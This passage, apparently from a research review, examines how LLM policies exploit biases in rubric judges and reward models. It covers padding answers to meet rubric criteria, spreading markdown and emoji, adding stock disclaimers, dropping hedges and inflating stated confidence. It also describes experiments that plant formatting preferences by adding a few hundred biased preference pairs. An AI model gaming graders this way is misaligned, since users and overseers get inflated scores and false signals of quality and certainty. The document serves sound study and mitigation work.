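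A policy would respond by writing more because it has no access to the rubric, and each extra sentence might state a fact the rubric lists. Suppose that one more sentence has a one-in-ten chance of meeting a criterion worth 3% of the weight. Adding it raises the expected score by 0.3 points out of 100, with no deduction unless the sentence contains one of the few faults listed in the rubric. The same is true of each further sentence until the policy runs out of plausible things to add.

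Mahmoud and colleagues found the correlations this would produce when they compared answers to the same prompt at different checkpoints. Pooling all the prompts hides the relationship, because hard prompts lower the rubric score and raise the number of errors. The share of presence criteria an answer met had a correlation of 0.53 with its length, while the share of faults it avoided did not correlate with length. Answers that met more presence criteria also made more factual claims and more false ones.

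However, the proportion of false claims didn't rise as answers got longer, so the drop in factual correctness ratings is weak evidence that the policy became careless with facts. The rating depends on the number of errors. An answer with one or two false claims should get a 5, and one with three or four should get a 3. If 5% of claims are false, an answer with 20 claims contains one error and an answer with 60 contains three, so tripling the length lowers the rating by two points even though each claim is as reliable as before. A patient who reads the whole of the longer answer does still encounter more errors.

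The instructions to the rubric-free judges also favored the original model, because they told judges to count false claims and to score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter answer with none. A judge without these instructions might have preferred the original less often. The researchers did not change the rubrics to test whether answers would stop getting longer, so the link between the rubrics' lopsided weights and the longer answers remains a correlation. They suggest reweighting the criteria or adding penalties as the next experiment.

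### Whether rubric judges favor length itself

Several studies that did not involve training find that longer answers score better on medical rubrics. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) asked two models for both concise and detailed answers. When asked for detail, one model's median answer grew from 506 to 1,905 characters and the other's from 824 to 2,519, and both models' scores rose. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared answers to the same question under the same judge and found that answers twice as long tended to rank better and get higher rubric scores.

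*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that judges reward length itself. Among answers to the same question, the typical correlation between length and score was between 0.60 and 0.74 for each of six judges. However, three sets of answers from one model had nearly the same average score as three sets from another model that were less than half as long, at 0.868 for the longer answers and 0.875 for the shorter ones. The paper concludes that these judges reward answers for covering more of the criteria, and that such answers are usually longer.

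This distinction does little to stop a policy from learning to write longer answers, because writing more is still the easiest way to cover more criteria. But it does affect the remedy. The length-debiasing methods described earlier remove a judge's own preference for long answers, whereas here the preference comes from the rubric's criteria, so even a judge that applies them accurately will favor long answers.

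Rubric training doesn't always lengthen answers. In *Health-SCORE* (2026), health answers averaged 683 tokens before training, 425 after training on human-written rubrics, and 364 after training on the paper's own, more scalable rubrics. The model in that paper started with longer answers than Qwen2.5-7B, so it may have had more padding to remove, and its rubrics may have penalized more faults. The paper adds that shorter answers can still contain other shortcuts.

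### A stopping signal from the policy itself

Calling three frontier models on every criterion at every checkpoint costs too much for routine use. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal that needs only the policy, called the self-internalization gap. At each checkpoint, they put the rubric in the policy's instructions and sample ten answers to each of 300 prompts. They then compute how probable the policy finds each of those answers with the rubric in view and without it. For an answer y to prompt x with rubric C, the gap is

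$$\frac{1}{|y|}\Big[\log \pi(y \mid x) \;-\; \log \pi(y \mid x, C)\Big]$$

averaged over all the answers, where |y| is the number of tokens. Say that an answer's tokens have an average log-probability of −0.6 with the rubric and −0.9 without it. The gap is −0.3. If later training raises the second figure to −0.75 and leaves the first alone, the gap narrows to −0.15. The policy has moved toward writing unprompted what it would write if it could read the rubric.

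Such answers make a good target because models are much better at following a rubric than at guessing one. The panel gave the original model 0.75 when it had the medical rubric, while the weak-judge policy, without the rubric, scored no higher than 0.38 at any checkpoint tested. The target was also stable during training, with scores between 0.75 and 0.83.

The gap closely tracked the panel's reward, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97 within each of the four runs. Under the weak judge, the gap narrowed until mid-training and then stalled or widened. It always reached its best value within 100 steps of the panel's highest reward, whereas the training judge's score kept rising almost to the end. Longer answers don't seem to explain the narrowing, because answers grew most in the runs where the gap stopped narrowing.

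Using the gap to decide when to stop had only a modest benefit in these runs, because quality declined slowly after its peak. Across the three policy sizes in the medical weak-judge setting, stopping at the gap's best step lost at most 0.13% of the panel's peak reward, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping where the training judge's score was highest.

A more basic limitation is that the gap measures only progress toward answers that satisfy the rubric. Under the strong judge, it kept narrowing through the final checkpoint, so a developer relying on it would have continued training, even though judges without the rubric preferred the original model by then.

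### Hiding part of the rubric

Yang and colleagues saw a sharper decline in runs that graded answers with GPT-4o-mini. In their medical run with Qwen3-8B, reference quality peaked near step 240. In science it peaked at 67.5% near step 200, then fell to about 46% at step 600. By then every science answer ran to the length limit, and the training judge accepted 89.5% of the criteria, compared with 46.0% for the stronger reference judge. Almost all the training judge's errors were criteria it wrongly accepted, and it rejected just 0.1% of those the reference judge accepted.

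The 600 steps covered the training prompts about 1.3 times. Both peaks came roughly halfway through the first pass, before the policy had seen most of the prompts, so repeated prompts can't have started the decline. In the medical run by Mahmoud and colleagues, which used the same judge, step 200 fell at the start of the third pass. The peaks came at similar step numbers but after very different amounts of training data, so developers shouldn't expect either number to carry over to another setup.

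As a remedy, Yang and colleagues propose Rubric Dropout, which randomly hides a fixed share of each rubric's criteria at every step but always leaves at least three. All 16 answers to a prompt are graded on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. An opening summary that satisfies "well-organized" then earns its reward only on the steps when that criterion is used.

| Share of criteria hidden | Medical peak | Medical average, steps 400–600 | Science peak | Science average, steps 400–600 |
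|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

*Reference score of the Qwen3-8B policy, in percent.*

Dropout barely changed the policy's peak quality, and all three science runs peaked near step 200. After that, the two runs with dropout fell by 18.0 and 16.4 points, while the run without it fell by 21.5. When the researchers extended the runs to two full passes through the data, the policies trained with dropout stayed ahead.

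A slower decline is roughly what we would expect from the method's arithmetic. Averaged over many steps, hiding criteria at random shrinks every answer's advantage by the same proportion, and GRPO's rescaling largely cancels that, so training still pushes the policy toward a shortcut about as strongly on average. Dropout makes that push less steady, especially when an answer's advantage depends on a single criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this as intuition and don't claim to have established the mechanism.

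Hiding criteria works less well when some are near-duplicates. If three criteria ask for clear headings in different words and each has a 50% chance of being hidden, all three are hidden only one time in eight. The researchers therefore tried grouping similar criteria and hiding each group as a unit, which raised reference scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points across six comparisons. The 2.8-point gain came from the later pair of runs in the only setting where each method was run twice. In the earlier pair, hiding criteria individually scored 1.1 points higher than hiding them in groups.

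The two ungrouped runs in that setting differed by about 3 points. The improvements of 6 and 7 points from ordinary dropout in science are much larger than that difference, but the medical improvements of 1 and 2 points are smaller. Hiding 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than hiding none, perhaps because too little of the rubric remained to describe a good answer. An earlier method that gives extra weight to the criteria that best separate the answers in a group did even worse.

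The reference judge in these experiments also graded with a rubric, so it would have missed some of the padding that the rubric-free judges detected. Dropout also can't add penalties missing from the rubric. *CARE* (2026) addresses that gap by changing the rubric during training. When an answer scores about as well as a trusted one but is clearly worse, the method rewrites the criterion that gave it too much credit or adds one that penalizes the fault.

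## Markdown, lists, bold text and emoji

A policy usually has to write more to meet more of a rubric's criteria, but it can reformat an answer without adding facts. Bolding a phrase takes four asterisks in markdown, the plain-text notation that chat programs display as headings, lists and emphasis. Many judges reward such formatting, and its prevalence can change a great deal during training. But formats don't all become more common together, and the strength of a judge's preference for a format is a poor predictor of how much its use will grow.

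### The same answer with and without a format

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) first counted how often different formats appear in existing preference data. On Chatbot Arena, bold text appeared in 7.6% of the answers people voted for and 4.5% of those they voted against. In the AlpacaEval comparisons that GPT-4 judged, the gap was wider, at 32.1% against 9.3%. Neither gap proves that judges favor bold text for its own sake, because stronger models may use more of it.

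They therefore ran a paired test. For each format, they collected 200 answers that used it and had several judges compare each answer with a version without it. A tie counted as half a win.

| Judge | Bold | Lists | Emoji | Exclamation marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5 | 75.75 | 86.75 | 80.5 |
| Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-8B | 99.25 | 88.75 | 97.25 | 77.75 |
| Pairwise-model-Llama-3-8B | 97 | 93.5 | 70.5 | 64.25 |
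| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 98 | 50.5 | 55 | 34.5 |
| FsfairX-Llama-3-8B | 95.5 | 68.5 | 15 | 28.5 |

*Win rate of the version with the format, in percent.*

The figure for GPT-4 Turbo and lists may be slightly too high. GPT-4 Turbo called 53% of those pairs a tie, and the figure calculated from the paper's counts of wins and ties is 71%.

All five judges strongly favored bold text, but they disagreed about emoji. FsfairX chose the version without emoji 85% of the time, and two other open models that Zhang and colleagues tested did so more than 70% of the time. Human voters also seem to prefer answers without emoji. On Chatbot Arena, 0.07% of preferred answers contained emoji, compared with 0.62% of rejected ones.

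FsfairX's training data may explain its aversion to emoji. Among the 700,000 pairs, emoji appeared in 0.50% of preferred answers and 0.61% of rejected ones. If this imbalance caused the aversion, a difference of about a tenth of a percentage point was enough to make the reward model lower its scores for emoji almost every time.

A win rate shows how consistently a judge favors a format, but not how large the bonus is. A reward model that adds 0.01 points for bold text and one that adds 2 points could both favor bold text 98% of the time, though the second would give a policy a much stronger incentive to use it.

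Paired tests also depend on the two versions being otherwise identical, which is hard to guarantee when a language model does the rewriting. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) uses a more careful procedure, in which a model rewrites an answer to strengthen a feature and then rewrites the result to remove it, so that both versions have passed through the rewriter. People then judge 100 of the pairs for each feature, which shows where a preference model's choices differ from human judgments.

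### Planting a preference in a reward model

To find out how much biased data it takes to create such a preference, Zhang and colleagues removed every pair with a formatted answer from UltraFeedback, a preference dataset labeled by GPT-4. That left 71,600 pairs. They then added a few pairs in which an answer with bold text or a list beat a version without that formatting, and trained reward models on the mixture.

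In the paired test, the reward model trained only on the filtered data preferred lists 51% of the time. Adding about 500 biased pairs, equal to 0.7% of the data, raised this to 77.5%, and just 100 pairs raised it to 71.5%. The preference for bold text increased less at first, from 57.5% to 61% with 100 biased pairs and 66% with 250, but reached 88% with 500.

Li, Cheng and colleagues repeated the experiment with 0.7% bold pairs and 1.4% list pairs. Their ordinary reward model then preferred bold text 89.0% of the time and lists 92.5%. Filtering the training data weakened the bias but substantially lowered the reward model's accuracy on a standard benchmark.

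A few hundred pairs are enough perhaps because the reward model can already detect bold text and only has to learn to connect it to the score. *SteerRM* (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into more interpretable features, and found features in the early layers that respond to markdown formatting, including the asterisks around bold text. These features transferred well between reward models.

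The reward model trained on the filtered data was not entirely neutral either. Its 57.5% preference for bold text is weak evidence by itself, because with 200 test pairs a neutral model would score at least that far from 50% about one time in thirty. But when Zhang and colleagues used it to pick the best of 256 answers from Llama-3-8B-it, which already formats heavily, the share of answers with bold text rose from 53.6% to 60.5%, and the share with lists from 67.5% to 69.9%. DPO training with this reward model also increased the use of both formats.

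Zhang and colleagues take this to mean that deleting formatted examples does not fully remove the bias. The reward model may, however, have scored answers higher for something that tends to come with bold text, such as a clear division into points, and not for the bold text itself. Picking the highest-scoring answers would raise the rate of bold text in either case.

### Bold text and lists over rounds of training

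For their main training comparison, Zhang and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-SFT, a model that rarely used bold text, and a reward model trained with both planted preferences. They ran DPO once on the full set of prompts, and separately in three rounds of 19,000 prompts each. In each round, the latest policy wrote the answers and served as the reference. They also trained a policy with PPO, and counted formats in two models that other teams had trained from the same starting point with more preference data.

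| Policy | Bold | Lists | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% |
| DPO, one round | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% |
| DPO, three rounds | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% |
| Iterative DPO by RLHFlow | 41.5% | 48.7% | 31.3% |
| PPO by OpenRLHF | 7.9% | 57.4% | 33.4% |

*Measured on AlpacaEval prompts.*

The paper plots the rates after each round without listing them, but it reports that the policy after the first of the three rounds was about as biased as the one trained on all the prompts at once. Bold text therefore rose from 0.4% to roughly 4% in the first round and gained a total of more than 20 points over the next two. The win rate's gains shrank each round, from 10.5 points to 7.6 and then 4.7. The slow start for bold text fits the toy model's prediction for a rare feature with a constant bonus.

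It's unclear whether the added formatting made the answers better. The win rate corrects for length but not for bold text, which GPT-4 favors, so part of the gain could come from formatting alone. But bold text can't have been essential to a high win rate, because OpenRLHF's policy had the highest in the table and used bold text in only 8% of its answers. RLHFlow's policy used it five times as often and scored slightly lower. Accuracy on GSM8K, a test of grade-school math, rose from 76.9% to 80.5% with three rounds of DPO but fell to 73.6% with PPO.

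Over the three rounds, bold text and lists gained similar numbers of percentage points, 26.5 and 28.6. In the toy model, however, a bonus should multiply a feature's odds. The odds of bold text grew about 99-fold and those of lists 3.4-fold, although the reward model preferred the two at nearly equal rates in the paired test (83% and 80%). The 99-fold figure is imprecise because bold text started at 0.4%, only three of 805 answers. Even if the true starting rate was 1%, the odds of bold text grew 36-fold.

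### Formats that move in opposite directions

The same paper counted formats in responses from models on the AlpacaEval leaderboard, including several that other teams had made by further training Google's Gemma-2-9B-it. SimPO and WPO are variants of DPO.

| Version of Gemma-2-9B-it | Bold | Lists | Exclamation marks | Emoji |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 86.9% | 79.4% | 50.0% | 6.0% |
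| SimPO | 90.9% | 76.3% | 31.4% | 4.1% |
| DPO | 94.3% | 84.0% | 40.1% | 5.3% |
| WPO | 96.4% | 82.0% | 43.9% | 8.9% |

Bold text became more common and exclamation marks less common in all three versions. Emoji appeared in about 48 answers before training, 33 (4%) after SimPO and 72 (9%) after WPO. These counts are small, so the fall could easily be chance and the rise is only moderately convincing.

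The SimPO version used ArmoRM as its reward model, and its changes mostly match ArmoRM's results in the paired test. ArmoRM strongly favored bold text, showed no preference on lists and penalized exclamation marks, and the policy's use of these features changed accordingly. Emoji use fell, although ArmoRM chose the version with emoji 55% of the time. That rate is too close to 50% to count as a preference.

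*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) trained a chat model to maximize the predicted chance that a user would respond with a "love" reaction. Answers became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, while average length changed by 2% or less. The researchers had checked before training that their reward model's scores correlated little with length, so longer answers were less likely to raise the reward.

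### Equal preferences, unequal growth

Judges usually prefer some formats more strongly than others, which makes it hard to say why one spreads faster than another. Ferrara and colleagues found that annotators liked length and markdown almost equally in MultiPref, a dataset with 30,847 judgments by 227 annotators. An answer counted as long if it had at least 1.5 times as many words as the answer it was compared with, and as formatted if it contained any markdown. Annotators chose the long answer over the shorter one about 73% of the time, which is a log-odds of 0.99. The log-odds of choosing a formatted answer over an unformatted one were 0.98.

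DPO on these judgments made answers longer but had little effect on how often they used markdown. A 0.5-billion-parameter model's answers grew from 289 tokens to 385, while its markdown rate rose from 58.3% to 61.8%, a change within the margin of error across three runs. An 8-billion-parameter model's answers grew by 68 tokens, and its markdown rate stayed at about 56%.

The smaller model had nevertheless learned the annotators' preference for markdown. Its implicit reward, the quantity that DPO adjusts, predicted new judgments 6.6 percentage points more accurately when the two answers differed in markdown than when they didn't. The gap was the same size for the larger model. So a policy can learn a preference from the data that hardly shows in what it writes.

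The KL penalty was too weak to have held markdown back. With β at 0.1, a bias of 0.98 would eventually multiply the odds of markdown by e^9.8, or about 18,000, and put it in virtually every answer. Training stopped after 1,000 steps, long before that point, so the two features must have grown at different rates.

Starting prevalence doesn't explain the difference either, at least as the toy model treats it. In that model, growth is fastest near 50%, and markdown started at 58%. Ferrara and colleagues' other experiment makes the difference harder to explain. They added signatures to answers from UltraFeedback and simulated annotators who preferred certain kinds of first name. Before training, the policy signed with a woman's name half the time. When two answers differed only in the gender of the name, the annotators chose the woman's name with log-odds of 0.95, slightly weaker than the real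 preference for markdown. With the same number of steps and the same β, DPO raised the probability of a woman's name to 96%.

The share of training pairs that differ in a feature probably matters somewhat. In 58.7% of the MultiPref judgments, one answer was long and the other wasn't, but only 26.4% differed in markdown, so DPO had less than half as many pairs to learn about markdown from. But the share in the signature data was 36.4%, and that difference from markdown is far too small to account for the gap between 96% and 62%.

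A more likely explanation is that a policy can vary some features more easily than others. Any answer can end with any name, and the choice takes only a few tokens in a fixed place. Whether an answer needs markdown, however, depends on the question. Suppose a policy uses markdown 99% of the time on 58% of prompts, such as requests for recipes and comparisons, and 1% of the time on the rest. If training raises the log-odds of markdown by 0.5 on every prompt, the overall rate increases by half a percentage point. If the policy instead used markdown 58% of the time on every prompt, the same change would raise the rate to 69%. Sampling many answers to each prompt would show which case is closer to the truth.

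Some of the signature data also isolated the feature unusually well, because the paired answers were identical except for the name they were signed with. In ordinary preference data, an answer with markdown differs from its partner in many other ways, and DPO can reinforce any of those differences instead. The biased pairs that Zhang and colleagues planted isolated the feature similarly well, which may be one reason bold text spread so readily in their runs.

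Length has none of these constraints, because almost any answer can be a little longer and a policy can keep adding sentences. By contrast, a yes/no count of markdown stays the same once an answer contains a single bold word, even if later versions add headings and a table.

Ferrara and colleagues adjusted the markdown rate to what it would be if answers were as long as before training, so that a method could not seem to remove markdown just by shortening answers. The adjustment also leaves out any markdown that came with longer answers, so the raw rate may have risen by more than 3.5 points.

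To remove a bias, their method, bias-adjusted DPO, learns a number θ for how much the annotators favor a feature. It adds θ to the DPO comparison when the preferred answer has the feature and subtracts it when the rejected answer does. θ starts at zero, so at first every pair gets the same weight of 0.5. For markdown, θ reached about 0.7 when all annotators shared a single value. With θ at 0.7 and a policy that still matches the reference, a pair won by the answer with markdown would get a weight of 0.33, and a pair won by the plain answer 0.67. The policy therefore learns more from judgments that went against the annotators' usual taste. In the smaller model, this reduced the 6.6-point gap in accuracy to 0.4 points or less.

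But we can't tell from the judgments how much of that preference was bias. Ferrara and colleagues prove that the same votes are equally consistent with markdown making answers better and with every annotator overrating it, so someone has to decide how much markdown a policy should use.

### When one feature replaces another

If a developer penalizes one feature, the policy may produce more of another that the judge also favors. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) named this effect in *Reward Bias Substitution* and worked out when a developer could detect it. Ferrara and colleagues saw what looks like an example when they applied Park and colleagues' length penalty, at its published strength of 0.02, to the MultiPref data. Answers shrank to 138 tokens, less than half their length before training, and the markdown rate rose to 70%, compared with 62% under plain DPO.

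This is suggestive, but it comes from a single run, and the policy had more or less broken. A separate reward model scored its answers below those of the untrained model. With answers that short, the adjustment for length must also rely on the few that were still long. At a quarter of the strength, the penalty removed 77% of the extra length and left the markdown rate at 63%, which is within run-to-run variation of the rate for plain DPO. The same penalty of 0.02 had worked well in the openchat runs described earlier, which produced Storm-7B. Zhang and colleagues found bold text in 84% of Storm-7B's answers, but they did not report the rate for the model it started from, so the penalty's effect on bold text is unknown.

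Lamparth and colleagues tested substitution more directly. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO for 600 steps and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens, with four runs at each penalty. At the highest penalty, answers averaged 170 tokens instead of 204. The model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Without the penalty, training changed neither confidence nor accuracy, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change.

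The model may have been exploiting a second bias in the reward model, but this is less certain. Expressions of doubt take up tokens, so a length penalty would discourage them even if confidence did not affect the reward model's scores. The effect was also fairly specific, since accuracy on multiple-choice questions and the rate at which the model gave in to users did not change detectably.

GRPO also gives a mechanical reason to expect substitution, because it divides by the spread of scores within a group. If differences in length account for most of that spread, correcting the reward model for length shrinks it, so every remaining bonus counts for more even though its size hasn't changed.

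Developers usually check a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers, but Lamparth and colleagues prove that no such check can rule out substitution. They construct four cases that have the same reward models, test answers and test scores but different starting policies. In one case, the correction works without side effects. In another, it works but increases a different unwanted feature. In the third, it increases another feature and makes the policy no better, and in the fourth, it overcorrects and lowers quality. To tell the cases apart, a developer has to train a policy, or at least select answers with the corrected reward model, and measure several features of the resulting answers. None of the 30 corrections that Lamparth and colleagues reviewed was published with enough information to do this.

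Substitution isn't inevitable. In *BiasReducer* (2026), GRPO with an edited reward model reduced both verbosity and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) without lowering answer quality. Correcting several features together may help, and correcting only one of two linked features can fail badly. Ferrara and colleagues' simulated annotators favored both women's names and names associated with Black people. When the researchers adjusted only for the preference for women's names, the adjustment removed 28% of that preference instead of 89%, and the policy still gave names associated with Black people a probability of 98.6%. The policy had concentrated on Black women's names, which satisfied both preferences.

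### Formatting in released models

Two open training recipes, Tülu 3 and OLMo 3, have public checkpoints from after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO and after a final stage of reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. Anyone could give each recipe's three checkpoints the same prompts and count the bold text, lists and emoji, but no such count appears to have been published. The recent evidence on formatting compares finished models, so it shows that they differ but not at which training stage the differences arose.

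*Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) found clear differences among released models in their use of bold text, headings and lists. In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) asked twelve models for essays. When told to write plain prose, eleven dropped markdown completely and the other nearly did, so heavy formatting is a default that an instruction can easily override. Freeburg also counted 28 pieces of markdown in ten samples from Llama 3.1 8B before any post-training, so some of the habit forms before any judge scores the model's answers.

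Freeburg regards the em dash as a remnant of markdown habits. The same model used it 0.49 times per 1,000 words before Meta's post-training and not at all afterward, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 used it 10.6 times. Post-training can evidently remove a habit as well as strengthen it, though we can't tell from a comparison across companies which stage was responsible.

A few studies have measured features other than formatting at successive training stages. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that agreement with users' mistaken views more than doubled in OLMo 3 during DPO and persisted through the final stage. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) tracked habits that Tülu 3 models had learned from their fine-tuning data. Some habits grew stronger in later stages and others weakened, in ways the researchers could not predict, but they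 generally did not disappear.

Open recipes may also be a poor guide to commercial models. *Not X, but When* (2026) measured a Mandarin sentence pattern that language models overuse. The pattern appeared 2.4 to 8.7 times per 10,000 characters in text from models available through commercial interfaces, but at most 1.4 times in text from any of twelve open checkpoints, several of them from the Tülu and OLMo families. Ten of the twelve used it less often than human writers.

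There is less evidence on emoji than on the other formatting features. The best counts still date from 2024, and no published curve seems to track emoji use through a training run. Measuring one would take many answers because emoji are rare. Llama-3-8B-it used them in 0.4% of its AlpacaEval answers, or about three. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.5% to 1%, researchers would need roughly 4,700 answers from each checkpoint, almost six times the number of prompts in AlpacaEval.

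## Hedging, caveats and expressed confidence

A pattern matcher can count bold text and emoji, but how sure an answer sounds is harder to measure, partly because researchers use "confidence" to mean several things. Suppose someone asks a chatbot for the usual adult dose of a painkiller. If it replies "I think it's 400 mg", "I think" is a hedge, which weakens that particular claim. If it replies "It's 400 mg. Always consult a doctor before taking medication", the second sentence is a caveat, which would fit almost any medical answer and leaves the claim as firm as before. The chatbot could also add "Confidence: 9 out of 10", a number that researchers can compare with how often its answers are right.

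Training can move all three in different directions, so a finding about one says little about the others.

### What calibration measures

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, stating 90% confidence on 60 of them and 50% on the other 40. It gets 42 of the first group right (70%) and 20 of the second (50%). The gap between confidence and accuracy is 20 percentage points in the first group and zero in the second. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps weighted by each group's share of the answers, which is here 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.12.

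A model can have no calibration error and still state confidences that don't help anyone tell a right answer from a wrong one. The same model could do this by stating 62%, its overall accuracy, on every question. Researchers therefore also report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. A constant confidence gives an AUROC of 0.5, and the original numbers give 0.60.

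Neither measure accounts for how the answers are worded. In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) imagines a model that reports 70% confidence in each of 50 trivia answers and gets 35 right, but words every one as "The answer is X." The model is perfectly calibrated, but a reader who sees only the sentences will trust 15 wrong answers.

### Why hedges disappear

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, tested how an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project scores hedges. They used common phrasings in 183 question-and-answer pairs about capital cities. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones ("I'm certain it's") scored 0.82, and hedged ones ("I think it's") scored −1.86.

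The preference data behind that reward model were much less lopsided. Hedges appeared in 4.47% of the texts that annotators chose and 5.02% of those they rejected. Emphatic phrases were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95% against 2.72%). In direct comparisons, annotators chose plain text over hedged text 9% more often, and emphatic text over hedged text 8% more often. They disliked hedges but did not particularly like emphasis.

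By the usual formula for reward models, a 5.89-point gap between plain and hedged statements means the plain one should win 99.7% of the time. A mild preference in the data seems to have become nearly absolute, much as a tiny imbalance in emoji did for FsfairX. The annotators' preference may also have been partly justified. People tend to hedge when they don't know the answer, so hedged texts may have been wrong more often, and the counts don't control for accuracy.

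To find out where in training the change happens, Zhou and colleagues asked models from different stages to answer questions and signal how certain they were. The base and instruction-tuned versions of GPT-3 hedged more often than they used emphatic phrases, while the version trained with RLHF used emphatic phrases more often than it hedged. Llama 2 showed the same reversal between its base and chat versions, but Meta had applied both instruction tuning and RLHF to the chat models. Only the GPT-3 comparison points to RLHF in particular, and OpenAI may have changed other things between those versions.

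The RLHF models turned emphatic even though the reward model preferred plain statements, because the prompts asked them to signal their certainty. That request rules out a plain statement, so the model has to choose between emphasis and a hedge. When the researchers didn't ask, nine deployed models used an emphatic or hedging phrase in only about 5% of answers.

Readers treat a plain statement as a confident one. In an experiment, 25 participants relied on both plain and emphatic answers about 90% of the time, but when an answer was hedged, they chose to look it up about 90% of the time. A policy that stops hedging will therefore sound surer to its users. Users also lose some information about which answers are more likely to be right, since the deployed models' hedged answers were right 32% of the time and their emphatic answers 53% of the time.

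### Stated confidence after PPO and DPO

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared a Llama 3 model before and after PPO, and a Tülu 2 model before and after DPO. The models were asked to give a confidence score from 0 to 10 after each answer. On a multiple-choice test of common sense, they gave mostly high scores after the training, whereas before it their scores had covered more of the scale.

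The researchers then attached random scores to existing answers and had reward models choose between them. When two copies of the same answer differed only in the score, the reward models consistently favored the copy with a high score (7 to 10) over the one with a low score (0 to 3), whether the answer was good or bad. This is direct evidence that the reward models favor a high score in itself.

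A policy can receive that bonus only if it outputs a confidence score during training, and ordinary training prompts rarely include a request for one. Leng and colleagues therefore ran PPO twice with the same reward model, once on ordinary prompts and once with such a request added to a quarter of the single-turn prompts.

| Llama3-8B policy | SciQ | CommonsenseQA | TruthfulQA | Professional knowledge |
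|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 0.093 | 0.208 | 0.461 | 0.431 |
| PPO, ordinary prompts | 0.068 | 0.173 | 0.425 | 0.408 |
| PPO, some prompts ask for confidence | 0.096 | 0.222 | 0.548 | 0.495 |
| PPO-M | 0.027 | 0.121 | 0.399 | 0.385 |
| PPO-C | 0.032 | 0.046 | 0.349 | 0.332 |

*Expected calibration error when the policy answers directly, without reasoning first.*

Leng and colleagues' figures for ordinary PPO are mixed, although they describe it as worsening calibration. PPO lowered this model's calibration error on four of six datasets and raised a Mistral model's on five of six, each time by less than 0.02.

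In the run that asked for confidence, the policy got 9.6%, 22.5%, 55.9% and 49.9% of the answers wrong on the four datasets in the table. These error rates almost exactly match its calibration errors, as they do on the two datasets not shown. A model that answered "10 out of 10" to everything would produce this pattern, so the policy had apparently stopped using the rest of the scale. The likely cause is the bonus for high numbers, since both runs used the same reward model and algorithm.

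The table's last two rows show the researchers' corrections. For PPO-M, they attach high and low confidence scores to both answers in each preference pair, then fine-tune the reward model to favor the high score on the preferred answer and the low score on the rejected one.

PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and changes the arithmetic. It removes the confidence score from the text, lets the reward model grade the rest, and compares that grade r̂ with a running average r̄ of recent grades. With the stated confidence s rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the reward becomes

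$$r \;=\; \hat r \;+\; 2\,(\hat r - \bar r)\,(s - 0.5)$$

Suppose the running average is 1. An answer graded 2 receives a reward of 2.8 if the policy stated a confidence of 9 out of 10, but 1.4 if it stated 2 out of 10. For an answer graded 0, the same confidence levels give rewards of −0.8 and 0.6. High confidence now raises the reward only for answers that the reward model scores above the running average.

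Both corrections lowered calibration error on every dataset in the table, and scores on two chat benchmarks stayed close to those of ordinary PPO. But on SciQ and CommonsenseQA, neither was clearly better than the pre-PPO model at separating right answers from wrong ones. Calibration improved mostly because the models stated lower confidence overall. The PPO-C formula also has a flaw that longer training might expose. For a given answer, the reward is linear in the stated confidence s, so a policy that fully learned to maximize it would always state 0 or 10, depending on whether it expected an above-average grade.

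### More disclaimers without more safety

Rubrics can reward caveats directly. In the medical run that Mahmoud and colleagues graded with the strong judge, the policy gained most on criteria that call for a safety disclaimer, such as advice to see a healthcare provider. Its score on these criteria rose from 25.6% to 60.4% of their total weight.

| Kind of criterion | Share of rubric weight | Before training | After training |
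|---|---|---|---|
| Safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mention of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| List of items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Specific assertion | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Style | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Something to avoid | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |

Disclaimers carried about a twelfth of the weight but produced over a fifth of the total gain, probably because they are easy to add. A specific assertion earns credit only if it is correct and the rubric lists it, whereas one stock sentence about seeing a doctor can satisfy disclaimer criteria on many prompts.

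Safety ratings did not improve with the added disclaimers. The three-model panel's average rating without the rubric fell slightly, although the panel's instructions explicitly gave credit for appropriate caveats. The trained model's extra false claims may have cancelled out the benefit. On HealthBench, whose rubrics put more weight on disclaimers, the share earned rose from 45.4% to 56.2%, while rated safety barely changed.

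These percentages cover only prompts whose rubric asked for a disclaimer. They don't show how often the policy added unwanted disclaimers, which would be a clearer sign of a habit of adding boilerplate.

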